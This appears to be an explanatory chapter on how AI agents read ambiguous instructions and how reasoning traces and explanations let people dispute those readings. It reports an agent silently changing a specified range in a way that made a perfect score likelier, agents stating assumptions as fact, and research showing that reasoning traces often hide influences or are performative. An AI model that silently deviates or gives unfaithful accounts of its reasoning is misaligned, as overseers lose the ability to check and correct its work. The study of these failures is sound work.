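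An agent can reasonably say nothing about an ambiguity when every plausible reading leads to the same action, or when the principal would obviously choose the reading it chose. Saying nothing is hard to defend when the result depends on the choice, as Inguglia's detection rate did. An agent can also fill the gap sensibly and mention it. The phone's owner would be unlikely to object to a short note that emergency contacts can still ring.

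### Deep research agents with incomplete questions

A deep research agent searches for sources over many steps, reads them and writes a long report with citations. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured what such agents do when the question lacks something they need.

They began with real questions. Three junior researchers, in electrical engineering, computer science and construction science, used an agent called DR Tulu for two weeks and rewrote any question whose answer disappointed them. Of 203 pairs of first and final versions, 176 had information in the final version that was missing from the first. Wen and colleagues sorted the omissions into three kinds:

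- scope, such as the period, place or population (45% of the 176 pairs)
- precise terminology (37%)
- preferences about the answer, such as criteria or format (33%)

About a fifth of the pairs lacked more than one kind of information. The participants shared only questions that had failed at the first attempt, so the figures describe only failed questions, and we can't use them to estimate how often people leave things out.

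Wen and colleagues then removed or blurred the same kinds of information in complete questions from three benchmarks (standard test sets): ResearchQA, ScholarQA-Bench and DeepResearch Bench. A language model rewrote the questions, and two of the researchers checked the rewrites. Three agents answered both versions: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with DR Tulu's tools. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer on how well it met the needs stated in the complete question. When all the removable details were gone, average scores fell by 26% to 65%, depending on the agent and benchmark.

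Another model sorted the responses into three classes. An "Ask" response puts a question to the user instead of answering. An "Assume" response recognises the gap, states an assumption and continues. An "Unaware" response shows no sign that anything is missing. On a sample of 192 responses, the model's labels agreed closely with human labels. The table gives the percentage of responses in each class for the questions with all removable details taken out.

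| Benchmark | Agent | Ask (%) | Assume (%) | Unaware (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0 | 12.9 | 86.1 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.9 | 13.9 | 73.1 |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5 | 15.5 | 84.0 |
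| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 1.0 | 51.0 | 48.0 |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 12.6 | 32.6 | 54.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi DeepResearch | 2.0 | 18.0 | 80.0 |

Unaware is the largest class in every case except DR Tulu on DeepResearch Bench, where Assume is slightly larger. Only GPT-5.4 asked with any regularity, in fewer than one run in five.

The agents asked even less when a question lacked only its scope. They never asked in eight of the nine combinations of agent and benchmark, and in the ninth they asked in 1.7% of runs. Yet missing scope was the most common omission in the real questions. A likely reason is that a question without a date or a place still reads as complete.

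These figures may make agents in general look worse than they are. Nobody had told the agents that a question might be incomplete, and DR Tulu does not support conversations of more than one turn, so it could not have received an answer to a clarifying question. The study also left out closed commercial products because they do not expose their search steps, and some of those products may ask clarifying questions more often.

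### A well-cited answer to a different question

One test question concerned nebulised tranexamic acid, a drug that patients inhale to control bleeding. The complete version asked about its benefits and risks for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. DR Tulu's answer dealt with that setting, including the care of children and when to go back to surgery, and scored 0.83 out of 1. When the question didn't mention tonsillectomy, the answer shifted towards patients who cough up blood from the lungs and scored 0.42.

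A surgeon who had typed the shorter question would have received a competent report about other patients, and checking the citations would not have revealed the error. Across the study, removing details made no significant difference to how often a citation supported its claim, which was about half the time for DR Tulu and about 70% for GPT-5.4. To find the error, someone has to compare the question the report answers with the one the user had in mind.

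An agent's search history may provide an earlier warning. When questions lacked details, a larger share of the agents' search terms came from neither the question nor the documents they had already found, which suggests that the models were filling the gap from their training. Wen and colleagues propose using this share to detect questions that are missing details.

Agents that carry out tasks rather than write reports can fail in the same inconspicuous way. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in four harnesses (the software that lets a model use tools) on 48 computer tasks, with versions that left the goal, the context or the restrictions unclear. Unclear goals often stopped the agents from finishing. When the restrictions were unclear, the completion rate fell by only 2.1 percentage points, but the share of runs that respected the intended restrictions fell by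 73 points. A principal who checked only whether the task was done would have seen almost no difference. The scoring was harsh, though, because half of these versions left the restriction out of the request altogether and the agents were still scored on it.

### Why stated assumptions went with worse answers

One result of the deep research study seems to count against telling the user anything. Wen and colleagues sorted the incomplete questions into four conditions by what was missing: scope, terminology, preferences, or all three. In three of the four conditions, runs that stated an assumption lost more quality than runs that showed no awareness of a gap.

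The agents were not assigned at random to speak up or stay silent, so the result does not show that stating assumptions makes answers worse. They presumably spoke up more often when the gap was obvious, and obvious gaps are usually hard to fill. Wen and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves.

Two of their examples show how it could work. In one, they removed the words "moderate-to-severe" from a question about how methotrexate treats atopic dermatitis, a skin disease. DR Tulu's answer covered the severe cases anyway and kept its perfect score, so there was little interpretation to announce. In the other, they replaced the species name *Duddingtonia flagrans* with "a fungus" in a question about the nets it uses to trap its prey. The answer stated that it interpreted the question as covering two kinds of fungal structure, and its score fell from 0.75 to 0.25. Keeping quiet about the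 interpretation probably would not have helped, because no agent could recover the species from the word "fungus".

The comparison also pools agents and benchmarks, which differ greatly in how often assumptions appear, so part of the gap may reflect the mix of questions. A fair test, which the study did not run, would give the same agent the same incomplete question many times and require it to state its assumptions in half the runs.

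The score also leaves out the main benefit of stating an assumption. It measures how well the answer fits the complete question, so a wrong guess loses the same marks whether or not the agent discloses it. But a user who reads "this answer covers bleeding from the lungs" can reject the answer at once, while a user who isn't told may act on it. Wen and colleagues' result is a good reason to ask more often when the gap is wide, but it doesn't justify leaving assumptions unstated.

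### Recognising ambiguity without raising it

An agent that says nothing may have missed the ambiguity, or it may be able to recognise it but not mention it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) looked for this second pattern in ten language models. They took 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of factual questions that human annotators had sorted into ambiguous and unambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for instance, has a different answer for each film version. They first had the models answer the questions, then separately asked them to judge whether each question was ambiguous.

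The table gives results for five of the models, tested without supporting documents. The middle column is 100 minus each model's accuracy on unambiguous questions.

| Model | Calls ambiguous questions ambiguous (%) | Calls unambiguous questions ambiguous (%) | Asks for clarification when answering ambiguous questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5 | 51.8 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o | 80.3 | 61.9 | 0.5 |
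| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8 | 30.4 | 2.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7 | 61.6 | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7 | 68.2 | 1.9 |

The very large gap between the first column and the last gives the paper its title. But the middle column weakens the claim that the models *know*. Qwen2.5-14B called nearly seven in ten questions ambiguous whether they were or not, which is closer to a habit than to recognition. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better, calling ambiguous questions ambiguous about 24 percentage points more often than clear ones. They can tell the two apart to some extent, but they show almost none of that ability when they answer.

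Su and Cardie also gave the models Wikipedia passages relevant to each question. This improved the answers, but the models asked clarifying questions even less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on ambiguous questions dropped from 2.3% to 0.3%. A relevant document can make a question look answerable without settling what the person meant. The finding is worrying for agents, which usually collect a lot of material before they act.

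The experiment tested models that are now several generations old, and its short factual questions are very different from an agent's tasks. Su and Cardie counted only clarifying questions and refusals, so a reply that specified which version of a film it was about would count as a plain answer, even though it tells the user what the model assumed. They blame the models' behavior on training that rewards answers people find helpful and gives little credit for admitting doubt, which is plausible but which they did not test.

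A model that can identify an ambiguity when asked about it may not have detected it while answering. Asking directly alerts the model that there may be an ambiguity to find, which is part of what opposing counsel does for a judge.

### Failing to notice and failing to tell

The principal cannot tell whether an agent missed a second reading or saw it and kept going, and most tests cannot separate the two faults. In Wen and colleagues' study, "Unaware" means only that the response showed no sign of awareness. *AgentAbstain* (2026) has the same limitation. It gave agents instructions with verbs such as "finalize", which could mean saving a document or completing a purchase, and "clear", which could mean archiving notifications or deleting them. In five such cases, no model raised the ambiguity with the user. Claude Opus, told to clear up three items, cleared one usage history and then asked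 about the other two, but only because it could not find them.

The difference matters because the remedies differ. If an agent fails to notice a second reading, the developer can have another model, or the same model in a separate step, argue for the best rival reading before the agent acts, as an opponent would in court. Su and Cardie's middle column shows that a model set to look for ambiguity will also find it in plain instructions, so the developer also needs a way to filter out readings that would not change the action.

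Running an agent several times on the same instruction can also reveal an ambiguity that nobody noticed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that an agent with an ambiguous instruction may follow different reasonable strategies on different runs, and that spelling out the success criteria made it more reliable. If five trial runs produce two different outcomes, the instruction probably has two readings. Matching outcomes are weaker evidence that it has only one, because the agent may make the same unstated assumption every time.

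None of this helps if an agent weighs both readings and tells no one. The agent needs a duty to report them, because permission alone may not be enough. In *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, the agent was allowed to ask about items tagged as assumptions but did not. The paper suggests requiring the agent to resolve every tagged item that would change the design before it releases the result, though it has not tested this.

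Ordinary prompting may not work well either. For each of 23 habits, Song and colleagues told two of Google's Gemma models to adopt the behaviour they showed least often. Instructions to use decorative symbols worked almost every time. The instruction about missing information raised the target behaviour from 1.6% to 11.6% of cases in the larger model and had no effect in the smaller one. This evidence is limited, because it comes from two related models and the target behaviour was not necessarily stating an assumption. Still, a developer who adds "tell the user about any assumptions" to a prompt should check that the agent does it. Asking the agent whether it does is unreliable, because models' descriptions of their own habits matched their most common behaviour only about half the time.

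A developer can find out which remedy an agent needs by giving it the instruction on its own and asking for every reasonable reading. If the list omits the rival reading, telling the agent to report its assumptions will not help. If the list includes it, the agent may have overlooked that reading during the task, or noticed it but not mentioned it. The agent's reasoning trace is the obvious place to check which happened.

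### A notice for "SNR in [7, 50]"

Inguglia's logs do not settle which fault Claude Code had. It replaced 7 with 8, the detection threshold, so it may well have seen that the two numbers were in tension. Whether it ever considered that the 7 might be deliberate is unknown. Two sentences to the principal would have made the choice visible:

> You asked for signals with SNR in [7, 50], but the search only counts detections above 8, so the 7 could be a deliberate test of weak signals or a mistake. I used 8 to 48, which leaves out the weakest signals and makes a perfect score more likely. I can rerun it from 7 if you want.

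The notice quotes the instruction, gives both readings, reports the choice and its likely effect on the result, and offers a way to undo the choice. It doesn't explain why the upper limit moved from 50 to 48, because Inguglia reports no reason for that change and giving none is better than inventing one. The agent could have written the notice before it knew the score, so nobody could suspect it of inventing the doubt afterwards to excuse a result. Stating the assumption was enough here because another run could correct the result. Before an irreversible action, the agent would have had to wait for an answer.

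The manuscript from Claude Code's run can't replace a report from the agent itself, because it never mentions the change or that the instruction had a 7 in it. It attributes the perfect score partly to lucky noise, noting that a signal of strength exactly 8 has only about an even chance of crossing the threshold. Other models wrote the text from the run's results and may never have seen the instruction, so the agent that made the choice has to report it at the time.

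Inguglia recommends that agents report every deviation from the specification. That rule would have covered Claude Code's change but not Codex's choice to use the range as written, even though Codex had also settled on one reading of an ambiguous instruction. Codex wrote in its manuscript that the range includes marginal signals on purpose, but this presented an assumption about what Inguglia wanted as fact. A better rule would require agents to report any phrase that could be read another way and so change the result, even when they follow the wording literally.

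## Using the reasoning trace as a record of the reasons

Inguglia had to guess why Claude Code raised the lower limit from 7 to 8, but the agent's reasoning trace may have included a sentence about the limit. If reviewers could rely on such traces, they would have written reasons for every reading without having to ask the agent.

### Text produced before the action

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it computes each token from all the text before it. Developers train reasoning models to generate working text before the answer. The working text can therefore affect the answer, much as writing out a long multiplication helps a person get it right. An agent may generate more working text after each tool result, before it chooses its next action.

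In some well-known training methods, nobody checks what the reasoning trace contains. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for correct answers in the right format, whatever the trace contained.

A trace seems better than a judicial opinion in some respects as a record of reasons. A judge writes an opinion for readers, often after she has decided, whereas a model produces its trace before it acts, and its developer has usually trained it to get the answer right rather than to persuade a reader. The trace may also include readings the model considered and dropped, which opinions often leave out. It also appears to satisfy the *Chenery* rule, because nobody could have written it after the action to defend it.

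### Who can read the trace

Few principals can read the raw trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude models, no setting returns it. A programmer can instead request a summary written by a different model. On newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5, the summary is off by default. The full trace comes back only in encrypted form, so that the programmer's software can send it back to Claude in the next exchange without anyone reading it. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic encrypts the traces to stop others from using them to train their own models without permission.

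OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning of its hosted models either, but programmers can opt in to a summary. In an example from OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the user asks for the capital of France. In the summary, the model recognises a well-known fact and considers adding a hint of the city's charm, but its answer is one plain sentence. The summary therefore shows an option that the model dropped, though a reader outside OpenAI cannot tell what else the raw trace contained.

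The raw trace is easier to get for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how firms that run the company's open-weight models can pass on the raw trace, a feature its hosted models lack. Outside investigators sometimes see raw traces too. Puduppully and colleagues report that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed the raw traces of a large group of interacting agents.

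Anthropic says that summaries preserve the key ideas, but a reader without the raw trace cannot check this. In a dispute about a reading, the important passage may be a single remark, such as that the 7 could be deliberate, and a summary of several pages of working could easily omit it. The reader also cannot tell whether a strange reason came from the agent's model or from the model that wrote the summary.

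The agent may not have its own trace when someone questions it. By default, OpenAI's models from before GPT-5.6 do not carry reasoning from earlier turns into later ones, while GPT-5.6 models do. If Inguglia had asked an agent running on an older model why it had used 8, the agent would have had to work out an answer from the visible conversation. That answer would be an after-the-fact reason, even if it sounded like a memory. Asking the agent to print its reasoning in the reply may not help, because several recent Claude models may refuse such requests.

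Developers may also delete their copies. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. For some customers, it keeps neither prompts nor responses after processing a request, according to its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic's retention period is 30 days for businesses that use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Short retention periods protect customers' privacy, but a challenge can take years, as it did in *Yates*. A principal who may want to challenge a reading later should therefore turn summaries on and save them during the run.

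### Planting a hint

A reviewer who does obtain a trace still needs to know whether it is faithful. Nobody has a list of a model's real reasons to compare it with, so researchers introduce a reason themselves and check whether the model mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, followed these steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and save its answer and trace.
2. Give it the same question with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it.
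3. Count the hint as an influence only if the model changes its answer to the hinted option.
4. For those answers, check whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is then

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

The logic is the same as in the experiment with federal judges, except that one model can answer both versions of the question.

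Chen and colleagues established this form of the test in 2025 with six kinds of hint. According to Young, when a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. When training led a model to rely on hints more often, it still mentioned them less than 2% of the time. Developers have since replaced both models several times.

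In March 2026 Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine families, using 498 questions from a general-knowledge benchmark and a set of graduate-level science problems. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. Among the answers Young scored, the hints changed 10,276. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the trace depended on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

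A reviewer cannot pick out faithful traces by their length or the size of the model. GPT-OSS-120B produced some of the shortest traces and had the second-highest faithfulness rate, while the model with the longest traces ranked tenth. Two 32-billion-parameter models scored 56.3% and 81.0%.

Traces acknowledged some kinds of hint much more often than others. The table gives the percentage of influenced answers whose traces acknowledged the hint, as classified by Claude Sonnet 4 and by a second method Young used. The table omits the sixth hint, which moved the wrong option to the top of the list, because it added no text to acknowledge and changed few answers.

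| What the hint tells the model | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) | Second method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| Tags attached to the question give this as the answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this option | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |
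| All five | 69.7 | 82.6 |

Young suggests that models discuss cheating readily because their training encourages them to flag it. An agent reading an instruction is more likely to meet the influences in the first two rows, such as its own earlier choice or the opinion of someone with authority. By Claude Sonnet 4's count, models acknowledged these influences least. Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers that found an even larger contrast on logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. For the same reason, an agent might not mention a clue that helps it choose a reading.

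### Why the two methods disagree

Over all five hints, the two methods differ by 12.9 percentage points. The second method first searches the trace for phrases such as "the professor said" and counts any match as an acknowledgment. If it finds none, three language models vote. Claude Sonnet 4 instead judged whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the trace depends on it to reach the answer. Suppose a trace mentions the professor's opinion, includes a remark that the model should think for itself, and then gives arguments that lead to the professor's option. The phrase search counts that trace as faithful, but Claude Sonnet 4 probably would not.

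A reviewer looking for leads needs only a mention, but one who wants to know why the agent chose a reading needs the stricter test. The choice of standard also affects which models look trustworthy. In Young's results, Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by one method and first by the other, and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth, although Young says that the ranking of models stays stable across the two methods.

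The wording of the hint also matters. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost twice what Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference partly to his more explicit hints, and partly to possible updates to the model and a looser standard for acknowledgment. Influences on an agent's reading, such as a phrase in a file it opened an hour earlier, are often subtler than a note about a Stanford professor, and we do not know how often traces include the subtler ones.

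Multiple-choice questions also make the test artificial. Their fixed options make it easy to tell whether the hint changed the answer, while an agent's reading of an instruction may shift by degrees. Because each model answered each question only once without a hint, Young may have counted a few random changes in answers as the hint's influence.

### One hundred answers that a hint changed

Young also compared the traces with the answers users would see, this time by searching both for keywords. On average, the keywords appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers.

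At these average rates, if a hint changed 100 answers, about 29 of the answers would mention it, and someone who read only the answers would miss it in the other 71 cases. About 88 of the traces would mention it, so the hint would appear in the trace but not the answer in at least 59 cases, and in neither in at most 12 or so. Reading the traces would therefore give a reviewer about three times as many leads as reading the answers alone.

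The reviewer does not learn the cause in all 88 cases, because a trace can contain a keyword without relying on the hint. By Claude Sonnet 4's stricter standard, the model acknowledges in about 70 of the 100 traces that its answer depended on the hint. Even a careful reader of the other 30 or so raw traces would get a wrong or incomplete idea of why the model answered as it did.

The gap between trace and answer varies widely between models. For GPT-OSS-120B, the keywords appeared in 93.0% of traces and in none of the answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, they appeared in 99.3% of traces and 79.9% of answers. Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they have recognised. At least part of it could have a less worrying explanation. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply of little more than a letter has no room for reasons. The figures measure what models disclose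 without being asked, which may be less than they would disclose if asked to explain.

### Correct answers with invalid traces

A trace may also not be a valid derivation of the answer. Puduppully and colleagues tested this with iGSM, a synthetic set of school-level maths problems for which a program can identify the quantities a correct solution needs and check every step.

In one of their examples, each salt marsh has 21 manatees, and each manatee has 21 salivary glands and 18 sections of ileum, part of the gut. The number of organs per manatee is the number of glands plus the number of ileum sections. A trace that added the number of manatees to the number of ileum sections would reach the same total, because there are 21 manatees and 21 glands, but the step would make no sense. The checker marks such a trace invalid even if the final answer is correct.

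They trained small models, about the size of GPT-2 (a language model from 2019), on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations. On problems of that length, the models' correct answers almost always had valid traces. On the hardest test problems, which needed 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers had invalid traces. More than half of the invalid traces passed the checks on form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, as in the manatee example. A person skimming the trace would probably miss such a mistake.

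They then deliberately damaged the training traces. Models trained on traces from entirely different problems never produced a valid trace, but they still answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly, mostly the short ones. On longer problems they did hardly better than a program that always answers zero. A trace can help a model reach the right answer without being a sound argument for it. Models trained on lightly shuffled traces did about as well as those trained on clean ones, even at 23 operations (60.1% against 58.0%), although none of their traces passed the check either.

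These results come from very small models and artificial problems, and Puduppully and colleagues draw a narrow conclusion from them. They accept that a model with an invalid trace may still have reasoned usefully internally, and they did not measure faithfulness. An invalid trace could be a faithful report of bad reasoning. Traces became less reliable as the problems grew less like the training examples. This is the most relevant finding for agents because they, like courts, face their hardest questions of interpretation in situations nobody planned for.

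### Text that continues after the answer is settled

A trace always comes before the action but may not come before the decision. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on nine open models in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*. They used the logit lens, a technique that shows which words a model's internal state favours partway through its calculation. At each step of the trace, they checked whether the model already favoured the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text.

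The trace matched the model's internal leaning on only 61.9% of steps. The most common mismatch, 58.0% of those detected, was a step where the internal leaning had stopped changing but the trace still presented the question as undecided. Replacing the text of these steps barely changed how often the final answer was right. The match rate varied widely between tasks. For one Qwen model, it was 4.4% on a set of planning puzzles and 89.7% on a set of knowledge questions.

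This resembles Judge Hutcheson's hunches, and it weakens the comparison with *Chenery*. The reasons always come before the action in the text, but some of them may be justifications for a choice the model had already made. The measurement is indirect, though, because it tracks only how strongly a model leans towards the correct answer, and a model can lean towards an answer without having decided on it.

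Findings like these lead to the position that people should not read traces as thoughts at all. On this view, the fluent first-person text is an intermediate step that helps the model reach an answer, and it resembles human deliberation because of the text the model learned from. Puduppully and colleagues found that a trace can inherit its coherence from the training data, which supports part of this view. If the position is correct, a reviewer who quotes a trace as the agent's reasoning makes the same kind of mistake as someone who treats a judge's discarded draft as the judgment.

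### What a mention in the trace is worth

According to Young, Baker and colleagues argue that an unfaithful reasoning trace can still be highly informative. It doesn't have to mirror the model's computation, as long as its contents correlate with the behaviour a reviewer cares about. Li and colleagues also accept that a trace can be useful even if it is a poor guide to when the model settled on its answer.

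In the 59 cases where the trace mentions the hint, but the answer doesn't, the trace provides information missing from the answer, which supports this reply. But the value of a mention as evidence also depends on how often traces mention a hint that made no difference. If that happened 10% of the time, a mention would be almost nine times as likely when the hint had changed the answer as when it had not, which would be strong evidence that it had. If it happened 80% of the time, a mention would give the reviewer almost no evidence. Young classified only the traces of answers that the hint had changed, so the study does not provide this figure. He has published the raw outputs, so someone else could calculate it.

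If a trace doesn't mention a factor, that is weak evidence that the factor played no part. Between one in eight and three in ten of Young's traces, depending on the method, did not mention a hint that had changed the answer.

In a dispute about how an agent read an instruction, the trace is most useful for finding out whether the agent noticed the ambiguity. If Claude Code's trace contained the thought that the 7 might be deliberate, the agent was aware of the other reading and did not report it. The thought is evidence of this even if it had no effect on the agent's choice. The Supreme Court used the Secretary's earlier documents in a similar way in the census case.

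Traces may not remain this informative. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In Young's study, however, the newer DeepSeek and Qwen models had more faithful traces than the older ones. A rate measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to the next, and someone has to repeat the test when the agent's model changes.

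### Why a trace does not commit the agent

A court commits itself to a reason by publishing it, but nothing in a trace marks which consideration the agent stands by. In a trace about the range, the model might consider that the 7 could be a typing error, that weak signals would lower the score and that the search needs a safety margin, and then write 8 into the configuration file without saying which consideration decided it. Inguglia could not have told from this what the agent would do with a range of [6, 50].

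An agent that gets the same task tomorrow will also not see today's reasoning trace unless someone supplies it, and with most commercial models the principal has only a summary of it.

Trying to turn the trace into a commitment could also make it unreliable as evidence of the agent's reasons. If developers rewarded models for traces that reviewers approve of, the models would learn to write their reasoning for an audience, and the trace would lose its apparent advantage over a judicial opinion. It seems safer not to train the trace for approval and to have the agent write a separate explanation for the principal, which can serve as the commitment.

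### Rerunning the case without the suspected factor

Some checks don't depend on the trace at all. Comparing the instruction with the output is enough to reveal that the 7 became an 8. To find out why, a reviewer can borrow the method of the hint tests and run the case again with one detail changed:

1. Save the instruction, the files and tool results the agent saw, and the exact version of the model.
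2. Run the task several times without changes and count how often the agent chooses the disputed reading.
3. Change only the suspected factor and run the task the same number of times.
4. Compare the readings the agent acted on, and ignore its explanations.

In Inguglia's case, the obvious factor to test is the detection threshold. A reviewer could lower it from 8 to 5, so that signals of strength 7 are no longer a problem, and leave the range at [7, 50]. Suppose the agent raised the lower limit in nine of ten runs with the original threshold and in one of ten with the new one. By Fisher's exact test, a standard way of comparing small counts, a difference at least this large would arise by chance only about once in 900 times if the threshold didn't matter. If the counts were six and four, it would arise about two times in three. Ten runs of each version can therefore reveal a strong influence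 but may miss a weak one. At Claude Code's speed, all twenty runs would take a little over an hour.

The repetition is necessary because a model may respond differently to the same input. Young reduced this variation by setting the temperature to zero. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and it can't be changed from its default in Anthropic's newer models.

In a long conversation, the reviewer may want to alter a message halfway through and let the agent continue from there. But with some of its models, Anthropic now returns an error when the messages before an encrypted trace have changed, unless the programmer agrees to drop the trace. Without the trace, the rerun would differ in both the suspected factor and the agent's access to its earlier reasoning. The reviewer can avoid this by starting both sets of runs from the beginning. If the agent's actions have effects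 outside the computer, such as sending an email, the reruns also need a copy of the environment where those actions do no harm.

A rerun can show that the threshold tends to affect how this model reads this instruction, but it can't prove that the threshold decided the original run. It can also miss a real cause when either of two causes would have been enough. If the agent would have dropped the 7 because of either the threshold or an example in the file that began at 8, removing only one of them doesn't change the result. The reviewer also has to suspect a factor before testing it. A remark about the threshold in the trace gives the reviewer a factor to test, and the test remains valid even if the remark is wrong.

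Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, trained a classifier to recognise unfaithful traces from the model's internal states as it generates them. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful traces, so guessing gives 50%. Over five datasets, the classifier averaged 74.9% on traces from a Qwen model and 73.7% on traces from a Llama model. A language model that only read the Qwen traces averaged about 57.5%, and on one dataset it did worse than guessing. Careful reading is evidently a poor way to tell whether a trace is faithful. The classifier still gets about a quarter of cases wrong, and it needs access to the model's internal states, so a principal who uses a commercial model would have to ask the developer to run it.

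## Writing an explanation that the person can dispute

A principal who wants to challenge an agent's reading of an instruction needs a stated explanation, in which the agent tells them why it read the instruction as it did. A reasoning trace is not enough, because it doesn't commit the agent to anything and most principals see only a summary of it. To serve the purpose of a written opinion, the explanation has to show the principal where they could disagree and what they would have to establish to get the reading changed.

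### Five parts of a disputable explanation

The explanation needs five parts, each of which opens the reading to a different objection.

1. The words the agent relied on, quoted exactly. The person can then see whether the agent overlooked a passage or used an old version of the instruction.
2. The reading it chose, in terms specific enough to compare with the result.
3. The best rival reading, put the way someone who favoured it would put it. An agent that mentions only a feeble alternative makes its own choice look inevitable.
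4. The reason the rival lost. Most disputes will be about this.
5. The information that would change the result, so that the person knows what to send.

Inguglia sets a lower standard. He defines auditability as how far an operator can reconstruct what the agent did, and why, from its logs and self-report. An agent could meet that standard without mentioning a competing reading of its instructions.

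An explanation of "SNR in [7, 50]" with all five parts might look like this. Its reasons are invented, because nobody knows why Claude Code raised the lower limit.

> You asked for signals with "SNR in [7, 50]", and the specification counts a signal as detected only above 8. I took the range to mean signals that the search should be able to detect, so I started it at 8. The best argument for 7 is that you wrote it. Signals between 7 and 8 would also show where the search begins to fail, and including them would not endanger the required 80% detection rate, because only about 2% of signals would be that weak. I still chose 8 because the specification describes the job as checking that the search recovers the signals we add, and a signal below the threshold is a poor test of that. If you want to know how the search performs near its limit, 7 is right and I should run it again. I also stopped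 at 48 instead of 50. Nothing in the instruction supports that, so a new run should go to 50.

A short notice would tell Inguglia that the agent had made a choice. This longer version also gives him the agent's argument, which he could have refuted in a sentence. His paper describes the second run as a probe of how the search behaves closer to the detection threshold, which is almost exactly the condition the draft gives for going back to 7.

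### Disputing a decision or changing the request

Someone unhappy with a decision can contest it or seek recourse, which means getting a different outcome by changing their own situation or request. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, use a loan refusal to show the difference. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would probably not have repaid. She wants to know what would get her the loan next time and enable her to repay it, such as paying off another debt first. An applicant who contests the refusal believes she would have repaid, and she wants evidence that the bank misjudged her.

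Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that recourse aims to change a future decision, while contestation challenges one already made. They also note that the decision-maker and the person affected cooperate over recourse but are opponents when the person contests a decision, since a bank, for example, gains little by helping people find its mistakes.

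Inguglia could have used recourse by writing "start at 7 even though the threshold is 8" and ordering another run. This is usually the quickest course for a principal, but it doesn't settle whether the agent's reading was wrong, and the agent may read the next instruction the same way. A colleague who had relied on the efficiency figure could not rewrite the instruction and could only argue that the figure was misleading.

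To dispute a decision, a person needs a standard for calling it wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues use the decision-maker's own aims, because they expect most disputes to end in negotiation rather than in court. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, so refusing someone who would have repaid is wrong by the bank's own aims. The bank cannot know who will repay, so it lends when it estimates that the probability of repayment is above a threshold it has chosen. A refusal is also wrong if the applicant's true circumstances put her above that threshold.

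An agent's reading can be wrong because the principal meant something else, or because the words and context already favoured another reading. Either is a good reason to change the result, but the agent has read badly only if it went against the evidence it had. For example, a principal who never hinted at wanting weak signals can fairly ask for another run, but not blame the agent.

Huang and Grote distinguish the evidence a person needs to trigger a review of a decision from the evidence needed to overturn it. They call a decision contestable if the person can get enough evidence to trigger a review. This lower standard suits most of an agent's readings of instructions, because a principal can review one in minutes.

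### What "you would have succeeded if ..." leaves out

Software that explains automated decisions often produces a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the person's details that would have reversed the result. For example, a refused applicant might learn that she would have got the loan if her income had been $5,000 higher. Such an explanation is easy to produce and understand, and it helps people who want to know what to change to get a different result. Both papers find it much less useful to someone who wants to dispute the decision.

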